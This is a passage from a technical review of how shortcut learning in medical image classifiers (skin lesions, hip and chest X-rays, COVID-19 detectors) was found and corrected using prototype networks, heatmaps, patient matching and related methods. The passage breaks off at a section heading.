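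To count the patch-related prototypes, the researchers used masks from earlier work that mark where the patches are. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it was present with a score above 0.1 overlapped with a mask. This gave 43 prototypes. The paper is inconsistent about the total. It twice gives 119 as the number of prototypes with any weight, but also says that disabling the patch-related ones reduced the number from 113 to 75, a difference of 38. Either way, roughly a third or more of the scoring sheet concerned the patches. The 20% rule is generous, since it includes prototypes that responded to something else in up to four-fifths of cases.

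The researchers then pasted patches into the 361 malignant photographs in the test set. The table shows the percentage of images that PIP-Net classified correctly before and after the researchers disabled the patch-related prototypes.

| Test images | Original PIP-Net | Patch-related prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
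| Benign, without patches | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

PIP-Net recognised about 242 of the 361 malignant lesions in the original photographs, but only 33 when a coloured patch was pasted beside each one. Disabling the prototypes that responded to patches raised the number to 237. In one photograph with a pasted patch, a malignant lesion scored 271.7 for benign and 48.1 for malignant. Disabling those prototypes cut the benign score to 0.2 and left the malignant score unchanged, so the patch had outweighed the evidence of cancer without reducing it.

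An ordinary test would not have revealed this. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the shortcut than without it, and a model that classified every lesion as benign would have been 88.3% accurate.

The case is less clear evidence that people can find shortcuts by looking at prototypes. Nauta and colleagues chose this dataset because they knew about the coloured patches, and they used masks to sort the prototypes. The rows of prototypes they published are also already divided into those that lie on patches and those that don't. Still, someone who didn't know about the patches would have had a good chance of noticing them. A benign photograph with a patch contained an average of 13.6 relevant prototypes before the repair and 2.6 after it, so about 11 were patch-related. Anyone who read the explanation for such a photograph would have seen many brightly coloured patches. Nauta and colleagues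 say that a person could also have picked out the relevant prototypes by hand, since there were only 119. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

### Earlier tests of the same shortcut

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made the masks in *Interpretations are Useful* by dividing each photograph into segments and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from what they took to be a typical Caucasian skin tone. They called the patches band-aids. An auditor can see that the patches have nothing to do with cancer, whether they are band-aids or calibration charts.

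Heatmaps of a standard network trained on these photographs were bright over the patches. Rieger and colleagues then trained another network with a penalty for using the patches. Their method splits the network's output into a part $\beta$ that comes from the patch's pixels and a remainder, and training minimises the usual classification error plus a multiple of $|\beta|$. On test photographs without patches, the AUC rose only from 0.87 to 0.89. The method needs a mask for every patch, so it can only correct a shortcut that somebody has already found.

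The same results show how a subgroup audit could have been misleading. The standard network had an AUC of 0.93 on all test photographs but only 0.87 on those without patches. This gap looks like the effect of a shortcut, but a network that Rieger and colleagues trained without any patched photographs had almost the same gap, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.88. The patched photographs may show lesions that are easier to recognise as benign.

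Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, therefore changed the photographs themselves. They were the first to paste patches into the 361 malignant images, after excluding 131 others where the patch overlapped the lesion. The share that a standard network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. To check that the patches had not hidden something important, the researchers filled the same areas with computer-generated skin, which had little effect. They also removed the patches from benign photographs in the same way. The share of these that the network classified correctly fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, which suggests that it relied partly on the patches.

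Nauta and colleagues then replaced every patch in the training set with generated skin and trained the network again. The new network recognised 83.9% of the malignant lesions, but only 51.2% when a patch was pasted in, even though its training images contained no patches. They suspect that the unfamiliar object made its predictions unreliable. If so, pasting tests somewhat overstate a network's reliance on shortcuts, because part of the drop comes from the object being unfamiliar. After its repair, PIP-Net lost only 3.6 points in the same test. The two networks are too different for a strict comparison, but PIP-Net's advantage makes sense, because once a prototype has no weight, a patch that matches it adds nothing to any score.

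The retrained network classified 99.3% of the benign photographs correctly after generated skin had replaced their patches, but only 58.6% of the benign photographs that never had patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur beside lesions that are more obviously benign. The patched photographs might also share some other feature, such as the camera, which the network could be using as a second shortcut. Neither study establishes the cause of the gap.

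The researchers found by accident that rulers were another cue. As a control, they replaced random areas of unpatched photographs with generated skin, and in a few cases the estimated probability of cancer dropped because the generated skin covered ruler marks. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive. The later PIP-Net study sorted its prototypes only by whether they lay on coloured patches and did not discuss rulers.

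### Searching for cues that nobody has listed

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, searched ISIC photographs more broadly, using a dataset of 25,331 images in eight classes. They used a heatmap method that traces a prediction back through the network and gives every internal unit and every pixel a relevance score. They compared the heatmaps across all photographs in a class and looked for clusters in which the model seemed to reach its prediction in an unusual way. A person then inspected the photographs in each cluster.

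Comparing the pixel heatmaps revealed a black circle that the researchers had added to 20% of the melanoma photographs to imitate the view through a microscope, because the circle appears in a similar place every time. It did not reveal the rulers. Rulers can lie anywhere in a photograph, so their heatmaps did not resemble each other and the images were scattered across the plot. When the researchers compared the relevance of internal units instead, the ruler photographs formed their own cluster. This comparison also revealed the coloured patches among ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markings among benign keratoses (harmless growths).

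They also grouped the internal units by how the model used them, and looked at the photographs for which each unit mattered most. This revealed rulers again, along with white hairs and a bluish tint. Another method, which extracts typical patterns of relevance for each class, picked out reddened skin in the photographs of moles.

This list includes much more than the coloured patches, but some of the cues on it are better established than others. When the researchers added the black circle to every test image, the accuracy of one network trained on the altered data fell from 87% to 28%. They ran no such test for the rulers or the coloured patches, so the evidence that the model depends on those cues is limited to relevance scores. Judging whether reddened skin or a bluish tint is a spurious cue also takes medical knowledge. Pahde and colleagues stress that experts have to look at an unusual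 cluster because it may reflect a valid but rarely used sign of disease. The archive was also already well known for its rulers and patches, so the researchers had reason to suspect these cues before they searched.

A search for unusual behaviour can also miss a shortcut that is too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of noise to half of the heart recordings in one class of another dataset. The affected recordings formed a cluster, but it did not look like an outlier because relying on the noise had become normal for that class. PIP-Net's scoring sheet seems to make common shortcuts easier to see, at least in the skin case, where a very common cue took up a large part of the list.

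Much of the paper is about reducing the work of labelling. Penalties such as the one used by Rieger and colleagues need a mask for every affected image. Pahde and colleagues start with a few images from a suspicious cluster and train a linear classifier to separate their internal activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights form a direction in the representation, and each image is scored by its activation along that direction, which indicates how strongly the cue is present. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels, retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The labels only need to record whether an image contains the cue, and the method can then generate approximate masks automatically.

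For rulers and coloured patches, the best directions ranked images with the cue above images without it almost perfectly, with AUCs that round to 1.00. Some of the highest-scoring photographs without a ruler label contained rulers that earlier annotators had missed. But these AUCs come from training on existing labels, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work with only a few examples from a newly found cluster.

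### A view for patients who cannot move

The hip X-rays were a harder test for prototypes because nobody had made masks for them. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 3,468 images with a fracture and 4,080 without, all from the hospital group Ziekenhuisgroep Twente. It classified 94.0% of the test images correctly. The researchers looked through the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture and noticed that 20 were active only on one particular view of the hip. Staff take this view only in the emergency room, when a patient can't move, and some of the images show the edge of the bed. People who can't move after an accident have often broken a hip, so the view itself is a good predictor of a fracture.

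This is the closest the study comes to finding an unknown shortcut by looking at examples, but the viewers had relevant background knowledge. They cite earlier evidence that networks can predict hip fractures from circumstances other than the fracture, and they had access to people who knew how the hospital takes its X-rays. An unusual angle in a hip X-ray is less obviously suspicious than a coloured patch on a skin photograph, which looks out of place to anyone. A machine-learning engineer might well notice that 20 prototypes share an angle and conclude only that the hospital takes X-rays from several angles.

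Nauta and colleagues disabled all the prototypes that belonged to this view. About half of the images with the view then scored zero. In one of them, the fracture score fell from 121.0 to 0.0. They conclude that the model had classified some of these images solely by the view.

That is likely but not certain, because of the way PIP-Net assigns patches. A broken bone looks different from different angles, so some of the 20 prototypes may have responded to fractures as they appear in this view. The prototypes compete for each patch, and a patch that has gone to a disabled prototype does not pass to another. A zero score therefore shows that the model has no other evidence on its sheet, but not that the disabled prototypes did not respond to the fracture. Similarly, in the same study's ankle results, one prototype for healthy ankles appears only in images taken from the front, and another covers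 the same joint from the side. The researchers consider it reasonable for the model to check that joint, even though each prototype is tied to a view.

A more direct test would count how many emergency-room views of patients without a fracture the model classifies as fractures. Nauta and colleagues don't report this count. They also don't give the hip model's overall accuracy after the repair, as they do for the skin model. The repaired model gives no answer for about half of the emergency-room images, which come from patients who are especially likely to have a broken hip. This is safer than a confident answer for the wrong reason, but it leaves the hospital without help on many of the images where help matters most. Nauta and colleagues suggest partly retraining the model after removing the shortcut prototypes.

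### Casts, text and prototypes with no clear meaning

Other prototypes were easier to interpret. In the ankle X-rays, one prototype that counted towards a fracture responded to casts and splints. Patients wear these after a diagnosis, so the researchers had meant to exclude follow-up images, and the prototype showed that some had been included by mistake. They propose removing every image in which the prototype appears, although this would also remove a few images where it responds to soft tissue.

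In the hip X-rays, a prototype from the first stage of training revealed that a few images have text in the upper right corner. Nauta and colleagues present this as a flaw in the data, not a shortcut, and the two stages of training make it possible to distinguish the two. In a third set of X-rays, which covers shoulders, arms and hands, rotated text did become one of the prototypes for normal images. The prototypes also helped uncover a labelling error in this set. An X-ray labelled "normal" was among the best matches for a prototype of surgical hardware in the hand. It contained metal, which counts as an abnormality in that dataset.

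The most important hip prototypes were harder to interpret. The one with the greatest weight for a fracture always lies where the head of the thigh bone meets its socket, although the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues point to white lines in these patches that might be signs of arthritis and bone loss. Both become more common with age, as do hip fractures. The model may therefore be estimating how old and fragile the patient is, which would help it predict fractures without detecting them. The second most important prototype always lies at the lesser trochanter, a bump on the upper thigh bone. The fracture is there in some images but higher up in others. The researchers leave open whether this prototype reflects real evidence at that spot or a shortcut.

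The ankle model also has a few low-weight prototypes that respond to soft tissue at the top of the foot or ankle, where the researchers could see nothing medically relevant. A trauma surgeon helped them compare the prototypes with medical knowledge. A prototype shows the parts of images that the model responds to and lets the viewer compare them, but a viewer who can't tell what these patches have in common can't know whether the model is using something irrelevant or something doctors have overlooked.

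### Matching patients by their records

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied the same diagnosis without showing anyone an example. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of them with a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case, including the scanner, department, technician, date, waiting times and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

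The researchers first tested how much of this information an image contains. They used a network already trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, condensed these to ten, and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers could predict all 19 facts to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for the priority of the order, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. The hospital's handling of the case, without any image, predicted a fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

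That made a shortcut available and useful, but did not prove that the fracture model used it. To check, Badgeley and colleagues retested the model on all 207 test images with a fracture and a similar number without one, chosen from the patients whose records most resembled those of the fracture patients. If both groups have the same mix of ages, scanners and priorities, a model that relies on these can no longer tell the groups apart, while a model that recognises broken bones should do as well as before.

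| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all five facts about the patient | 0.67 |
| Matched by facts about the patient and the hospital's handling | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58. The model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves. An audit that matched patients only by age and sex would have missed this. The test does not show which of the 19 facts the model used, because they are related to each other. For example, matching by pain and falls also evened out the fracture rates between patients scanned on the two most common scanners.

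Looking at patches of X-rays would hardly have revealed these cues. No part of an image shows whether a doctor marked the order as urgent or which technician was on duty. A scanner leaves traces, but they can be spread over the whole image. In the representation that Badgeley and colleagues used, X-rays clustered mainly by scanner, so the nearest neighbours of a hip X-ray would often come from the same machine, but a viewer would just see more hips. Pahde and colleagues had a similar problem when they brightened some of the chest X-rays in one class. Their clustering method grouped the brightened images together, but the brightness was not apparent from the example images for the units involved.

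The emergency-room view in the Dutch data is a visible trace of the same kind of circumstance, which is why prototypes could reveal it. Matching would also be a good way to resolve the doubts about that case, because a model that had learned only the view would do no better than chance at telling fractured from unfractured hips within the same view.

The New York result applies to a fairly crude model. It was trained on only 572 images with a fracture, and the researchers shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the finer breaks. Software had inferred the labels from radiologists' notes, and a fracture in the notes may not be visible in every image of the patient. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with a better model, which Gale and colleagues had built from Australian emergency-department X-rays. That model had about twice as many training images and a higher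 rate of fractures. It also first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching.

The Australian data had fewer recorded variables to match on, so some dependence could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt Nauta and colleagues' remark that any deep-learning method would probably exploit the link between immobility and fractures. It also shows that matching can clear a model of suspicion. Prototypes are less suited to this, because a viewer who finds nothing suspicious among them may have failed to recognise a suspicious one.

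Badgeley and colleagues add that such a shortcut can do harm even if the model's predictions are accurate. A doctor who already knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as independent evidence, although the score partly reflects the fall. The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the five facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the facts together. The difference is small, but it means the doctor would count some of the evidence twice.

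The main obstacle to such an audit is that it requires records. Badgeley and colleagues could match by scanner and order priority only because Mount Sinai had stored both with the images. The largest public collections of medical X-rays contain neither technical details of how staff took each image nor information about how the hospital handled the case.

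## Chest X-rays pooled from several hospitals

Researchers who pool X-rays from several collections rarely have records as detailed as those Badgeley and colleagues used, but they nearly always know which collection each image came from. That is enough to test a model on images from a new source, or to vary the link between source and disease and see how the predictions change. Studies of COVID-19 and pneumonia have done both. Some also examined prototypes, so readers can compare what each kind of evidence contributed.

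### How pooling creates a shortcut

Developers pool X-rays because labelled images of any one disease are scarce. Each source leaves traces in its images, and if the disease is more common in one source than in another, a network can use those traces as a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did.

Suppose a training set from hospitals A and B has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A share $s$ of the sick patients comes from A, and the same share of the healthy patients comes from B. The rule "an image from A shows the disease" is then right for a share $s$ of all images. At $s = 0.5$ the rule is no better than chance, and at $s = 0.9$ it is right for 90% of images. At $s = 1$ it is always right, so using signs of disease instead can't make the model more accurate on the training set. Researchers call this extreme case "worst-case confounding". Joseph Janizek, who studied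 it in COVID-19 models, told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that techniques for reducing weaker associations don't work when the association is perfect.

### COVID-19 detectors that read the margins

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately from chest X-rays. They suspected worst-case confounding from the start because images of such a new disease were scarce. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models. The researchers therefore built a model representative of dozens of studies and varied it to get hundreds of models to audit, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

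The models did well on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals. The researchers then trained models on the second dataset. They expected less confounding because its images came from a single region, but these models lost a similar amount of performance on outside images. Changing the network architecture made little difference.

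Such a drop is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cue the models are using. To find it, the researchers used heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm. Two further tests showed that the models depended on features unrelated to the disease. In one, the researchers swapped the written text between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and found that the models' predictions depended on it. In the other, they used generative networks to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. These altered images, known as counterfactuals, usually fooled the models. The text swap is the more specific test because it changes one cue that has nothing to do with the disease. A generative network can change many things at once, including the lungs, so someone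 still has to compare the two versions and judge which changes are medically irrelevant.

Janizek warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". The audit used no example-based explanations, but the same warning applies to looking at only a few neighbours or prototypes.

Some COVID-19 models do transfer to new hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the model's own source and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets. The similar AUCs suggest that the model relied little on cues specific to its source. However, it found only about half of the COVID-19 cases at the chosen threshold, far too few for a reliable diagnostic tool.

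How a dataset was assembled seems to strongly affect which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the shortcut is available in that dataset. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. A person browsing examples could easily miss a slight difference in sharpness.

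### Eleven mixtures of two hospital systems

The COVID-19 audit compared models trained on existing datasets, so the researchers could not set the strength of the link between source and disease. *Demonstrating the risk of imbalanced datasets in Chest x-ray image-based diagnostics* (2022) describes a pneumonia experiment in which the researchers controlled that strength. They took 1,099 training images labelled pneumonia and 1,099 labelled as something else from each of two collections, ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health and CheXpert from Stanford.

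They then built 11 training sets. The share of pneumonia images that came from the Institutes rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points, and the rest came from Stanford. The images without pneumonia had the opposite mix. Every set therefore had equal numbers of images from each class and from each source, and only the link between source and label changed. The researchers trained one ProtoPNet on each set, with ten prototypes per class.

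They tested every network on three sets of images. In one, all the pneumonia images came from the Institutes and all the others from Stanford. The second reversed this, and the third drew half of each class from each source. A network that recognised only the source would score 100% on whichever of the first two matched its training data, 0% on the other, and 50% on the balanced set. The networks trained on the most extreme mixtures came very close to this pattern because they had learned to identify the source.

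The network trained on balanced sources did best on the balanced test, but it classified only 63.89% of the images correctly. This low accuracy helps explain why a network would rely on hospital traces. With a 60-40 split, predicting from the hospital alone is right for 60% of the training images, which is close to the best network's accuracy on the balanced test. With a 70-30 split, it is right for 70%, which is higher. Accuracy on the balanced test fell noticeably even when the training sources were only slightly imbalanced.

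The researchers repeated the experiment with an easier task, separating X-rays with any abnormality from those without findings. The best network, again the one trained on balanced data, reached 73.01% on the balanced test. The effect of imbalance was weaker but still present at every unequal split. This fits the same explanation, since the easier task gives the network a more useful medical signal to use instead of the hospital rule. The researchers trained only one network per split, so small differences between neighbouring splits could be due to chance.

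These results come entirely from the test sets, and they are enough to establish that the networks used the source. The prototypes were included to show how the networks recognised it.

### Why ordinary prototype maps are too coarse

ProtoPNet marks the part of an image that matches a prototype by stretching a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell becomes a square 32 pixels wide, and smoothing blurs its edges. A line of small print and the shoulder next to it can easily fall into the same bright area. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) also points out that each cell in the network's last layer depends on a large part of the original image, so the pixels that made a cell match a prototype may lie outside the highlighted square.

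The example is a picture of a horse galloping on grass, from a public dataset in which 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. One prototype's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained both grass and a watermark, so the map could not show which of them mattered.

Gautam and colleagues' solution, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Let $s$ be the image's score for one prototype. PRP first assigns all of $s$ to the grid cell that matched best, because max pooling ignored the others. It then divides $s$ among the 128 numbers in that cell according to how closely each one, $z_c$, agrees with the corresponding number in the prototype, $p_c$:

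$$R_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k \gamma_k}\,s, \qquad \gamma_c = \frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\epsilon}.$$

If there were only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.09, the first would receive about 90% of the score and the second 10%. From there, PRP works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

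$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. In the convolutional layers, the method counts only positive contributions. It produces a map at the resolution of the image. For the horse, the map was darkest on parts of the watermark's text.

The chest X-ray study measured how much better these maps were. The researchers used random noise to replace the half of each image that a map marked as least important, then recorded how far the similarity scores fell. If the map is good, the scores should fall only slightly, because the important half of the image is still intact.

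| Training data | Average drop, ProtoPNet maps | Average drop, PRP maps |
|---|---|---|
| All pneumonia images from Stanford | 13.07% | 9.70% |
| Balanced sources | 52.58% | 48.37% |
| All pneumonia images from the Institutes | 12.47% | 12.92% |

PRP's advantage is small by this measure, and in one case PRP did slightly worse. With balanced sources, each kind of map left out enough to cut the scores by about half. PRP maps are sharper and easier to read, but these figures are only modest evidence that the maps are more accurate.

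### Printed text and chest tubes among the prototypes

In the network trained with a 90-10 split, the researchers looked at a prototype for images without pneumonia, most of which came from Stanford. The four training images that matched it best contained various kinds of Stanford's printed text, and the PRP maps were bright over it. When the researchers overlaid the maps of all the prototypes in a class, text stood out even at a 60-40 split. With balanced sources, the maps concentrated on the centre of the image, where the lungs are.

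A viewer with PRP maps but no prior suspicion would probably notice this text, because it appeared in all four images and is obviously irrelevant to pneumonia. However, nobody tested this. The researchers expected to find text, and they circled it in the published pictures.

The test sets show that the extreme networks recognised the hospital, and the maps show that some prototypes responded to text. This evidence doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the networks relied only on annotations from the source, because sharpness and contrast can also reveal the source. The researchers did not remove the text, or swap it as in the COVID-19 audit, to see whether the predictions changed.

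The prototypes were most useful for finding possible shortcuts that the test sets could not reveal. Several responded to medical equipment, including chest tubes, drips and glucose bottles. In the network trained on balanced sources, a prototype for images without pneumonia responded to chest tubes. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, which this study placed in the class without pneumonia, so the network could treat a missing tube as evidence of pneumonia. The balanced test set could not reveal this because it was balanced only by source. *Demonstrating the risk of imbalanced datasets in Chest x-ray image-based diagnostics* doesn't report how much the tubes affected the predictions, so they remain an unconfirmed shortcut that a subgroup audit could test.

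### Why deleting a prototype may not remove the shortcut

The obvious remedy for a prototype of a text tag is to delete it. Gautam and colleagues tested this on photographs of traffic signs. They added a yellow square that looked like a sticky note to every stop sign in the training set and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised every stop sign with a note and hardly any without one.

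None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the note on ProtoPNet's own maps, though prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. The researchers removed prototypes one at a time and in pairs, and accuracy fell only when 6 or 8 was among those removed, which agreed with the maps. They then deleted both 6 and 8 and retrained the final layer, which sets the weight of each remaining prototype.

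| Network | Stop signs with a note recognised | Stop signs without a note recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 6.5% |
| Prototypes 6 and 8 deleted | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Deleted, then final layer retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Retraining could not create new prototypes, so the other eight must already have contained information about the note. An auditor who trusted the maps would have deleted two prototypes and declared the network repaired.

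For a second network, only half of the training stop signs had a note. PRP maps for one test image showed all ten prototypes responding to the note, some strongly and others weakly. This network still recognised 94.6% of stop signs without a note, so the response did little harm in this test. Sticking notes on other signs would have better tested whether the network could be misled.

Nauta and colleagues had more success when they switched off PIP-Net's prototypes for coloured patches. But they had masks that identified the relevant prototypes, and they did not retrain the remaining weights. Gautam and colleagues recommend cleaning the data instead. They treat the PRP maps from a class's ten prototypes as ten views of each image and use these views to group the images, so that those with an artefact can be separated from the rest before training.

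### Forbidding a shortcut

Bontempelli and colleagues also consider deletion fragile. In one of their networks, both prototypes for a bird species had learned the same coloured square, so deleting them would have left nothing to classify that species with. When the researchers forced the two prototypes to differ, one still learned the square and the other learned nothing useful. Once a network can classify its training images by a square, further training does little to make it learn other features.

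Their method, ProtoPDebug, therefore forbids the shortcut and trains the network further. A person looks at the training images that match each prototype best, with the matching area highlighted. If the area looks irrelevant, the program cuts it out and adds its representation to a set $\mathcal{F}_y$ of forbidden patches for class $y$. The person can also forbid a patch for all classes, or add a good patch to a set $\mathcal{V}_y$ to be kept. Training then continues with two extra terms in the loss:

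$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\ f\in\mathcal{F}_y} \text{act}(p,f), \qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\ u\in\mathcal{V}_y} \text{act}(p,u).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, and $\text{act}$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score. The first term is the forgetting loss. For each class, it finds the prototype most similar to a forbidden patch and penalises that similarity. Once that prototype has moved away, the loss penalises the next most similar one, so the shortcut can't simply return in another prototype. The second term, the remembering loss, encourages prototypes to stay close to the good patches. Training minimises the network's usual loss plus $\lambda_f\ell_{\text{for}} + \lambda_r\ell_{\text{rem}}$, where $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the strength of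 each term. The person then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until nothing looks wrong.

The main alternative was IAIA-BL, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*. It requires a person to mark the relevant pixels in individual images. If the mask $m$ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\text{attr}(p,x)$ is the map of prototype $p$ on image $x$, the penalty for an image of class $y$ is

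$$\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y}\lVert(1-m)\odot\text{attr}(p,x)\rVert+\sum_{p\notin\mathcal{P}^y}\lVert\text{attr}(p,x)\rVert.$$

The first sum penalises the class's own prototypes for responding outside the marked area, and the second penalises other classes' prototypes for responding at all. A forbidden patch applies to every image, whereas a mask applies only to the image it was drawn on, so forbidding patches should save a great deal of work.

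To compare the two methods, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species. The test photographs had no squares. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained on clean photographs. With masks for three images, IAIA-BL was no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet, and even with masks for every training image it did not match the network trained on clean photographs. This is good evidence that forbidding a patch is an efficient repair, but the experiment did not test how well shortcuts can be found, because the researchers had planted the squares and supplied the corrections before training began.

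### Branches, sky and then the sea

To test natural shortcuts, the researchers looked for bird species that a ProtoPNet recognised partly by their surroundings. They pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and compared networks trained with and without backgrounds. They selected the 20 species, out of 200 in the dataset, for which the background mattered most, then corrected the prototypes of the worst five.

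In each round, ten people with no special training, recruited online, decided whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. The researchers treated a patch as background if at least 80% of the participants agreed that it was.

| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No clear agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| Second | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
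| Third | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

At first, the prototypes included branches for two species and the sky for a third. Most of these disappeared after the first correction, but a prototype for another species now responded to the sea. In Bontempelli and colleagues' first version of the experiment, from May 2022, a chain appeared after they forbade branches. Removing one shortcut can lead the network to the next most useful one, which an auditor who stops after one round may miss.

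In the published version, the average F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 is high only if a model finds most images of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class. The gains ranged from 0.01 for one species to 0.26 for two others, and there were only about 28 test photographs per species. The first version, which had no online participants, reported an average of 0.62.

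Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. This is encouraging for the method, but the question was very easy. The researchers had already established that the background was a problem and asked only whether a patch lay on it, so participants did not have to decide what might be irrelevant. But they also did not need to know in advance that the network relied on branches or the sea. Their task was less demanding than finding an unknown shortcut, but more useful than confirming one the auditor can already name.

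### COVID-19 again, with prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues then applied ProtoPDebug to the data from DeGrave and colleagues' audit. The 250 training images with COVID-19 came from one collection and the 7,390 without it came from ChestX-ray14, so an image's source fully determined its label (worst-case confounding). The 1,744 test images came from two other collections. The researchers left out X-rays that showed other diseases to make shortcuts easier to identify.

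They themselves inspected the prototypes and forbade only obvious mistakes, such as areas outside the body or on the arms and elbows. Over four rounds, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Both versions of the paper report these figures. Without the remembering loss, the score was 0.44 in the third round and 0.40 in the fourth, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 with it.

The score more than doubled, but the final network was still poor. Bontempelli and colleagues don't state how they calculated F1 for this test, but the starting value suggests that they averaged it over the two classes. A model that labelled every test image as COVID-19 would score 0.51 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, an average of 0.26. The original network did predict COVID-19 too often, so it may have given almost every image that label, as would a network that had learned to recognise ChestX-ray14 and treated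 everything else as COVID-19. Tossing a coin for each image would give an average of about 0.49. If the reported figures are for the positive class alone, the final score is no more impressive, since labelling every image as COVID-19 would give 0.51.

The prototypes helped here by showing the researchers where to intervene, and the test on outside hospitals confirmed that the changes improved the network. But the researchers already knew from the earlier audit that models trained on this data relied on irrelevant cues. They also used ProtoPNet's coarse maps, which are good enough to identify an elbow but may not separate a line of text from the tissue beside it.

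They had also switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a real training patch, because it drew the prototypes towards the shortcuts. Viewers instead judged each prototype by the images that matched it best. Projection helps people see what a prototype stands for, but it can also strengthen a network's reliance on a spurious cue.

By the final round, the researchers thought the remaining prototypes looked acceptable. They suggest that a medical expert could improve the network further by marking the relevant parts of the lungs. This would help if the network was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but not if the two collections differ in sharpness or contrast, because those differences also appear inside the lungs.

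## Neighbouring X-rays matched by their printed text

Developers with only a few hundred X-rays of a disease often start with a foundation model, a large network that others have already trained on a broad collection of data, and fit a small classifier to its representations. This requires fewer labelled X-rays than training a whole network, but if printed text strongly affects the representations, every classifier built on them can inherit the shortcut. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. The work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin.

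The foundation model was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet to give each picture a representation close to that of its caption. Two pictures therefore tend to have similar representations if similar captions would suit them. PubMedCLIP's developers continued this training with radiology images and their captions.

### A classifier that worked on one source

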